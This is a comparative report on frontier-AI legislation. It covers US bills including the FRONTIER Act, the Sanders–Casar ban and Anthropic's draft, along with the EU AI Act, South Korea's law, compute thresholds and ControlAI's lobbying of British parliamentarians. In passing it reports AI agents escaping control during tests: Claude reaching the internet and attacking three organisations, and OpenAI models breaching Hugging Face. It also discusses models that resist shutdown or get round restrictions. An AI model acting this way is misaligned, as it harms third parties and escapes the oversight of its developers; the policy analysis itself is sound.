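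A company moves up a tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $20 billion trying to build superintelligence and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, and would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an audit. The tiers suit companies that sell chatbots, but investors can fund a laboratory for years before it has a product.

The verification organisation would check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines almost exactly as California does. A model could easily pass this test if it risked only a smaller catastrophe. At Leigh's figure of $5 million a life, a one-in-ten chance of an incident that kills 100 people has an expected cost of $50 million, and a popular model could be worth more than that. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all of the roughly 340 million Americans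 would have an expected cost of $1.7 trillion, which few models could justify. But this result depends on the one-in-a-thousand probability, which nobody knows how to estimate.

The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's release, development or use inside the company if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court. In November, British MPs found that their own law lacked this emergency power.

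Whether anyone could use it well is less certain. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but provides for that official's appointment in a single clause of the definitions. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises this. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, on licences for verification organisations and on which changes to a model require a new assessment.

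### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed the draft was genuine and said it contained "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the threshold in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order blocking the model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could act first and defend its decision afterwards. Judges can move quickly in an emergency, but Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its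 ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators.

The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft has no matching instruction to weigh the harm of not blocking it. His objection seems overstated, since a judge who has to decide whether a model is about to kill 50 people will already have that harm in mind.

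The criticism of the evaluators is stronger. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Under the FRONTIER Act, AI companies would also hire their own checkers, but a checker could lose its licence for passing a dangerous model.

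Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in three areas: security inside AI companies, failures of containment, and AI that automates AI research. He attributes its weaknesses to the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic, which he thinks has made the company more concerned with protecting itself from officials than with ensuring they can stop a dangerous model. This is speculation about motive, but it is consistent with the draft, which requires the government to win in court before it can block anything. A court would be a useful check on an administration that wanted to punish a company it disliked, but the FRONTIER Act also provides for judicial review, without delaying action until a court has ruled.

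### Defining superintelligence

The FRONTIER Act does not define superintelligence. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does, but its definition matters little because no ban or fine depends on it. Alex Sobel's bill and the Sanders and Casar bill would impose prison sentences, so their wording matters much more.

Sanders and Casar use human performance as their threshold. In the summary they published on 3 September, a system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. When they unveiled the bill three weeks later, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". That is a higher bar, though it may only be a reporter's shorthand. Neither version specifies how many tasks make a broad range or which humans to use for comparison. The choice of humans matters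 because a model might write better contracts than most adults but worse ones than most lawyers.

Sobel's bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, would ban AI systems that could seriously damage British security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A court could apply this test without measuring a system's intelligence. It would ask whether the system could defeat the human authorities, which is what worries supporters of a ban.

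This definition might cover systems that are not superintelligent. A narrow hacking program that could shut down police computers across the country would arguably render an authority ineffective. Banning such a program may be a good idea, but calling it superintelligence would be odd. Prosecutors would also find it hard to show that a system could overpower a government without letting it try, so they would have to rely on simulations and expert opinion.

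Sobel told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that "we need to take back control", echoing the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. Both the definition and the speech present such AI as a threat to sovereignty, which might appeal to MPs with little interest in AI.

### A brilliant mathematician who can't run an office

A company could train a model that outperforms experts at mathematics and programming but cannot reliably manage a calendar, check expense claims or organise a meeting. Today's best models come close to this.

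Whether the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act cover the model initially depends on the computation used to train it, not on its abilities. If the company used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, neither bill would cover the model, however good it was at mathematics. If the company then used another 0.3 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. The FRONTIER Act would then apply, because it counts later training. Hawley and Blumenthal did not specify whether later training counts, so it is unclear whether their bill would apply too.

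Both thresholds will probably become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a dangerous model may eventually need far less than 10²⁶ operations. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could propose any new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

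The model would not count as superintelligent under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, which requires a system to match people across "most domains or tasks", because most paid work resembles office work more than mathematics. The company might still have to watch its next version, since the definition also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to qualify.

The Sanders–Casar bill is the only one of the five proposals that would almost certainly ban the model. It bans any system with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and an expert programmer that works day and night would very probably do that. It is less clear whether the model can perform a broad range of tasks, which would also bring it under the ban. A prosecutor could argue that mathematics and programming together are broad enough, and a defence lawyer could point to the expense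 claims.

Sobel's main definition probably would not cover the model, because a system that can't organise a meeting seems unlikely to outmanoeuvre a government unless its programming ability makes it exceptionally good at hacking. But his bill would also restrict precursors to superintelligence, and the model might be one.

Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluation of the model, and its provisions on automated research might also apply. The government could block the model only with evidence of an imminent disaster, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency power also requires.

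The Sanders–Casar bill seems to identify the danger best. A model that speeds up AI research could lead to superintelligence even if it never learns ordinary tasks such as handling expenses, and a test of general ability would not detect it until late. But the bill proposes a ban, when closer inspection might be enough.

### Precursors already in use

The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, lists six of them, and would ban any system that has even one. One of the six is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can do this and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their description, leading companies already have systems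 that the bill would ban.

The sponsors' press release makes a narrower reading hard to defend. On that reading, "automate" could mean doing all of AI research without people, which current models don't do, and the doubled pace that METR found may not count as "greatly" accelerating it. The ban on possession and funding also extends well beyond the leading companies. A university that had downloaded a capable programming model would possess it, and a small business might too.

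Reason adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. There is a good case for including it, because nobody intends to lose control of an AI system, so a law limited to intent would rarely apply. But combined with such broad traits, it could expose an ordinary engineer to prison for improving a programming assistant.

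Sanders and Casar have said, in effect, that they mean to cover existing systems. In a statement from Sanders's office, Sanders called for an immediate pause because companies admit the technology is "escaping their control", and Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Their plan is also less drastic than instant criminalisation. They say the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities" from models, and would supervise the destruction only of superintelligence itself.

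This reply is reasonable for hacking or resisting shutdown, since a company might train a model not to do either and keep selling it. It works badly for automating research, because the ability to write and test software is much of what customers pay for. If the sponsors want programming assistants to stay legal, they need to limit how much a model may speed up AI research and who may use it for that.

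Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. The existing bill would be a poor model because it uses the term once and never defines it.

Gary Marcus, who had told senators in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, also objected to the ban, though as a supporter of regulation. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. The bill would make it American policy to seek similar bans abroad, but the American ban would not wait for them. Marcus is right that a ban with no end date is hard to justify on the grounds that we don't know how to control these systems, because people may eventually learn how. A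 later Congress could repeal the ban, though Congress often leaves laws in place long after the reasons for them have gone.

### Federal law or state law

American states have acted faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, so Congress now has to decide whether a federal bill should override them, which is known as pre-emption.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal rules in their place. Senator Ted Cruz tried to keep the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Some senators were also more worried about losing state laws on children and musicians than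 about catastrophic risk. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal those laws.

Obernolte and Trahan then proposed federal rules in exchange for limits on state laws. Their first draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the override. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but thought the override was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

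The FRONTIER Act, which came seven weeks later, has a narrower override. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws, and their attorneys general could help to enforce the federal rules. The sponsors' summary leaves unclear whether the override covers existing laws, because it refers to "new" obligations but names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. It also mentions no three-year limit, so the override may be permanent.

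*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues for avoiding "a patchwork of state regulations". That argument is stronger for frontier models than for most products, because a company trains one model for the whole country, and reporting the same incident to several states would not improve safety in proportion to the extra paperwork. The usual reply is that states can experiment and Congress is slow. If so, a weak federal law would be worse than none, because it would stop the states from improving on it.

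The value of overriding state laws therefore depends on what replaces them. Under the FRONTIER Act, states would give up some control over disclosure and audits. In return, the Secretary of Commerce would gain the power to stop a model, and the new under secretary would have to review the rules on safety frameworks at least once a year, but would not have to change them. Residents of California would probably be safer, provided the new office had enough staff. Under Anthropic's draft, states would give up similar control and get less in return. Hashim says the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, and that only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company will rewrite it.

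### Bills that nobody expects to pass

Neither Sobel nor Sanders had a realistic chance of passing a law this year. The British government opposes Sobel's bill. Members often bring such bills to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Republicans control both houses of Congress, and Trump has resisted tighter regulation.

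A bill that won't pass can still be useful to its sponsor. It gives supporters a specific proposal to endorse, as a number of current employees of AI companies have done with the Sanders–Casar bill. It can also help the sponsor find allies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, were already aligned against data centres, and suggested that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. The bill can also be an opening bid in negotiations, which seems to be how Casar now treats the broad ban. But bad drafting can give opponents an easy target, as the precursor traits did.

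There is little evidence that either bill has changed a government's position. Sobel's bill would oblige ministers to seek a worldwide ban. Twelve weeks after he introduced it, Andy Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, but he did not ask for a ban, and the incidents with AI agents had given him a separate reason to act. In the US Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September. Sources told Semafor that the senators were motivated mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of extinction (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Their bill has a procedural advantage over the others because Thune leads the Senate majority and Cruz chairs the committee that would consider it.

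California's SB 1047 is the best example of a failed bill that influenced later legislation. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts to suggest something better. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used their advice in SB 53, which dropped the shutdown requirement but kept a duty to publish safety plans and report incidents. Newsom signed SB 53, and its threshold of 50 people or $1 billion then reappeared in both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. But SB 1047 had passed both houses of the legislature, so Newsom had to explain his veto and had some incentive to offer an alternative, whereas the proposed bans have put no such pressure on Burnham or Trump.

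## Laws that passed in the European Union and South Korea

The European Union and South Korea passed laws that put safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Both laws began for reasons other than catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act started as product-safety legislation, and South Korea's AI Basic Act aims mainly to strengthen the country's AI industry.

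### How the AI Act came to cover models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and applied most of its duties to high-risk uses. It imposed almost no duties on companies selling general-purpose models for the models themselves, because the drafters assumed that an AI system's danger depended on its purpose.

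Ministers from the member states agreed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. They wanted to apply some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to decide later which rules would apply and how. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own text, so it had time to respond to ChatGPT.

On 17 April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They wrote that the AI Act was "meant to cover specific high-risk use-cases" and that powerful general-purpose AI needed its own rules. They shared some of the concerns in the open letter calling for a six-month pause, but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They promised to add rules for foundation models (then a common term for general-purpose models) to the Act. They also asked Joe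 Biden and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a world summit on AI. Britain held one that November.

All 12 members were working on the Act, including its two lead negotiators, according to Inquirer News' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023). They came from five of the Parliament's seven political groups: three from the centre-right, three Greens, and two each from the socialists, the liberals and the conservatives. They could carry out their letter's main promise themselves, whereas most letters from politicians ask somebody else to act. On 14 June the Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for a text that would have required developers of foundation models of any size to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy.

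The pause letter probably helped, since members were citing it within weeks. But SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported that a group of AI experts had also just urged the EU to widen the Act, including Timnit Gebru, a critic of talk about extinction. People who feared a catastrophe and people who thought that fear was a distraction wanted the same change to the law, so neither group deserves all the credit.

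### Why three governments objected

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy told the other member states that they opposed binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI and that the Act should regulate those applications, much as Australian businesses would argue a year later. They proposed that developers instead follow codes of conduct, at first without fines. The French and German governments also feared that new duties would stop Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg from catching up with OpenAI.

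The Parliament's negotiators refused to drop the rules. One of their better arguments concerned small European firms. If the law covered only uses of AI, a firm of 20 people that built a hiring tool on an American model would have to show that the tool was safe, but it couldn't inspect or retrain the model. The American developer could do both but would have no duty to. This argument supports duties on developers, which people worried about catastrophe would also want. It holds even without a risk of extinction or a serious accident.

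Spain chaired the ministers' side of the negotiations, which ended on 8 December after about 36 hours over three days. Under the deal, developers of all general-purpose models would have light duties, and only developers of the most powerful models would have heavy ones. Developers who gave their models away under open licences would be exempt from some of the light duties, which suited Mistral. The Parliament gave final approval in March 2024, by 523 votes to 46, and the duties for models began to apply in August 2025.

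### What counts as systemic risk

The Act calls the danger from the most powerful models "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market or society, and can spread widely as other companies build on the model. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text, includes the recital that gives examples of systemic risk, beginning with "major accidents" and "disruptions of critical sectors". The recital also mentions chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, problems of control, disinformation and discrimination, but not extinction.

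Recitals explain a law without imposing duties. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 addresses catastrophic risk more explicitly. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the law. Signatories must assess four risks in every model above the threshold: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

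Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documents, inform the companies that build on the model, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the article. Open-licence models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also:

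- test the model, including by attacking its safeguards
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the authorities
- protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack

Unlike the licences Altman proposed in 2023, none of this requires the developer to get permission before releasing the model.

### What 10²⁵ operations means

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total (European Commission, *Article 51*). Amendments to the Act in 2026 did not change this threshold.

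Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can make a rough estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter for each token.

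A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a little below the 10²⁵ threshold. The same model would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

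At the speed of the chips in the earlier example, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $3 an hour would cost about $21 million. This fits the European Commission's estimate of tens of millions in its guidance, and its observation that only a handful of companies build such models. A compute threshold is useful mainly because developers can work out before training whether they will have duties, and a university with a small model can tell that it will have none.

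The European threshold's weakness is that computation is only a proxy for danger. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion at a time, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training computation at 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the European threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models would also fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶, although American government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

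LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) describes two more ways a developer can stay below the Act's computation threshold. The developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation, or improve a model through reinforcement learning, which may take much less computation than the original training.

The Act partly addresses this problem, because crossing 10²⁵ only creates a presumption. A developer above the line can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria the Commission should consider, starting with the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold. These powers depend on officials noticing a dangerous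 small model in time, and LexisNexis described the Commission as short of resources for the job.

### The Commission's powers and the research exemption

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers exceed those of Australia's and Britain's institutes. The Commission could keep a model out of the European market, but it probably could not stop a company from training or running the model in California.

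The Commission may soon find out how far its other powers reach. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said Claude had got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described as the first test of enforcement. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could follow in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

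Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission's best reply may be that the duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That reply seems fairly strong if the agents ran on a version of a model already on sale in Europe, but the exemption fits better if they ran on something unreleased. OpenAI could also argue that its breach came before 2 August, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone for it.

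California's law had the same problem. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Scott Wiener called this omission a mistake. Both laws work less well before a company starts selling a model, and the British committee's proposed controls on models under development would fill roughly that gap.

### South Korea's higher line

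South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1 on 26 December 2024, 12 days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol over his declaration of martial law. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a law firm's note in Korean, records that the Act merged 19 bills: 12 from the opposition, five from the ruling party and two from members of both. The parties agreed on AI during a constitutional crisis, probably because the Act included something nearly everyone wanted. It was meant to make the country more competitive, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026).

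The summary at the top of a press release from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed a national AI commission, a safety institute, support for research and data centres, and rules for high-impact and generative AI, but left out the duties for the most powerful systems. By the time the Act came into force on 22 January 2026, officials were presenting those duties as a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The EU and California already had such duties in force, so South Korea was first only among countries.

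These duties are in Article 32 of the Act. A company has to identify, assess and reduce a system's risks over its whole life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the ministry. Lawmakers left the threshold to a decree. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the ministry's public notice of the decree set it at 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the European figure. The ministry had looked at rules abroad, including the American 10²⁶ standard, which Biden had used in his 2023 executive order and California later adopted.

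Two accounts of the decree could mislead readers. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, but the figure is a total number of operations. A speed of 10²⁶ operations per second would be about 2.5 million times what 100,000 of today's chips can reach together. More seriously, Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the signed version dropped the draft's safety provisions. This is hard to reconcile with what officials said when the Act took effect. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, had also reported a month earlier that the ministry would keep the draft largely unchanged. The signed decree therefore very probably kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

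ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that, to qualify, a system must both exceed the compute threshold and be capable of posing systemic risk. In Europe, either high computation or a decision by the Commission is enough. The Commission can therefore list a dangerous model that took little computation to train, but the Korean ministry can't. When the Act came into force, Korean officials acknowledged that no model anywhere met all the conditions.

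The penalties are small too. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has suspended fines for now. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in revenue $300 million. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a Korean-language report for the American think tank ITIF, Kim and Omar (2025) objected that compute thresholds and similar reporting duties burden companies with paperwork without making them more accountable, though Article 32 has probably produced very little paperwork or accountability so far.

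### Anthropic's figures

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many used "considerably less" (quoted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong; backslashN, 2026). These totals include reinforcement learning.

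Most of these models therefore fall outside South Korea's safety duties, however capable they are, and would fall outside the main duties in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. Europe's threshold covers more of them. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, guesses that some of Anthropic's mid-sized models use about 450 billion parameters at a time and were trained on 60 tokens for each of those parameters. On those figures, the formula gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below South Korea's threshold but about seven times the EU's. However, Kaplan's statement is also compatible with some models being close to 10²⁵.

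Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models may still have needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁶ could cover the largest models. But Nesov also estimates that recent improvements let a developer do the same work with a third of the computation. On those figures, a model as capable as one of last spring's largest would now need about 10²⁶ operations, and another improvement of the same size would reduce that to about 3 × 10²⁵. If legislators kept lowering the threshold, it would gradually cover ordinary models from companies with no dangerous products.

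Kaplan was discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first proposed. It measures how badly a raw model predicts text, so it reflects improvements from more efficient training methods that a count of operations would miss. Kaplan thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It omits the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of what they know about writing code, and a regulator would have to trust the developer's figures or get access to the model.

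A compute threshold is probably best used to decide which models to test, with the heavier duties depending on the results. Europe's presumption comes fairly close to this. Using a threshold this way would not make Lord Goldsmith's plan to monitor chips and data centres workable, because that plan becomes harder to carry out as models need less computation.

### Canada's bill

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, before South Korea had passed its law. The Act was part of Bill C-27 and was aimed at "high-impact" systems. In November 2023, as the EU negotiations neared their end, the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems.

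The AI half of Canada's Bill C-27 was in some ways tougher than the laws that passed. A minister could have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm, and someone who knowingly released a system likely to cause serious harm could have gone to prison for almost five years. But the committee considered the privacy half first and had not reached the AI half when Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025. After that spring's election, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

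### Why some legislatures acted

The EU and South Korea both had AI bills under way before ChatGPT, so their legislators could amend an existing text instead of drafting a new one. Britain and Australia had no such bill, and by the time they had considered the matter, governments had become more interested in economic growth. This is probably the best single explanation for why the EU and South Korea passed laws and the other two did not, although Canada also had a bill and failed to pass it.

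The measures combined with AI safety rules may also have affected whether the rules passed. Korean legislators combined safety duties with money and support for industry, which gave them a reason to vote for the whole package. In Canada, a privacy reform in the same bill held up the AI rules. However, the EU passed its Act without much money for industry.

Institutions could explain some of the difference. No prime minister can suspend the European Parliament, and its members wanted to finish before the June 2024 elections. Canada's bill died when its government was in trouble, but South Korea's passed during a far worse crisis. Having few AI companies at home might make it easier to regulate them, but that doesn't explain why California passed a law when Canada and Australia did not.

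The EU, South Korea, Canada, Britain, Australia and the US Congress are only six cases, and there are almost as many explanations, so anyone can pick one that fits most of them. The cases are also weaker evidence than six independent decisions would be, because they influenced each other. South Korea took account of an American threshold, and Canada's later amendments followed the European debate.

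South Korea's law on frontier AI covered no model when it took effect. If a law must bind at least one developer to count as a success, the EU is the only success among the six.

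## Campaigners and companies behind the speeches

The members of the European Parliament who called for rules on general-purpose models in 2023 were responding partly to an open letter. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, prefers to meet legislators one at a time. Leticia García Martínez, who runs its work in the British Parliament, counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026 in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Parliamentarians attended all but 14 of them.

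### A 45-minute briefing

Most of these parliamentarians knew little about AI beyond using ChatGPT for small tasks, and one staffer thought it was good only for chicken recipes. The briefing therefore starts with the names of prominent people who have warned about AI. García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that if an unknown campaigner says AI could cause extinction, lawmakers will ask for proof. A campaigner who hands over the 2023 extinction statement can instead attribute the claim to its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the AI companies.

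The campaigner then uses short phrases, such as "AI is grown, not built", to explain why those people are worried. Press cuttings and polls suggest that constituents care too. The campaigner asks the parliamentarian to sign a statement and suggest a colleague who might be interested.

García Martínez thinks a dense argument may persuade someone in the meeting and then be forgotten, so the phrases are deliberately short. The aim is for parliamentarians to repeat them to colleagues and the public, and the briefing has worked if they turn up in Hansard.

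### What the signatures mean

In its British statement, ControlAI notes the warnings about extinction, says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Staffers and MPs had warned that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". About a third of those briefed signed in the early months, and the rate later rose to almost half. After the first 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing colleagues and recruitment got easier, so some later signatories were probably following people they trusted.

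*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the most detailed assessment. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They report that 125 legislators had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three staff did the work.

They rank this among the fastest British campaigns they could find, but the ranking depends on whether one counts peers. ControlAI signed up roughly 70 MPs and peers a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. Its Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so it gained only about 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. But it had a popular cause and well-connected leaders, while ControlAI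 started with no contacts and a subject few MPs had heard of.

The statement does not mention a ban, so signing it does not imply support for one. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose among its supporters, but on 8 January he asked for shared definitions and global standards, not a prohibition. The September 2026 letter asking Andy Burnham to back a ban had more than 70 signatories from the two houses, including 15 former ministers, according to Stan. The milder statement had more signatories.

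Supporters also have their own aims. Baroness Berger leads the campaign in Parliament, according to Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026). She told Ahmed that success would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI, as well as formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat.

### Phrases that reached the Lords

Twenty peers other than ministers spoke in the two debates of January 2026, and four of them thanked ControlAI. Hansard (2026) records that Lord Fairfax thanked it for its support "in preparing this speech" and that Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick thanked it for "helpful briefings" from its policy advisers. Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked it in the second debate, three weeks later. In that debate, reproduced by Westminster Brief, Lord Stevenson said that his speech was his own work and that he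 had consulted no other agency, though he also thanked a research centre at Glasgow University for recent discussions.

Four phrases appear both in ControlAI's material and in the speeches:

| ControlAI's wording | In the Lords | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies" | Fairfax, 8 January: "Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and CEOs of AI companies" | The list of people who signed the 2023 statement |
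| "AI is grown, not built" | Foster, 8 January: "not built in a piece-by-piece fashion, like a machine, but grown"; Clement-Jones, 29 January: "grown" | AI researchers, who often say this |
| People understand perhaps 3 per cent of how AI works | Goldsmith, 8 January; Clement-Jones, 29 January | The podcast on which Dario Amodei said it |
| "upend international stability" | Foster, 29 January: "upending international stability" | None obvious |

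Fairfax's description of who signed the 2023 sentence on extinction is the best evidence of borrowing from ControlAI. He named the same three groups as ControlAI, in the same order, and said that ControlAI had helped him. The sentence itself does not describe its signatories, so he did not get the description there.

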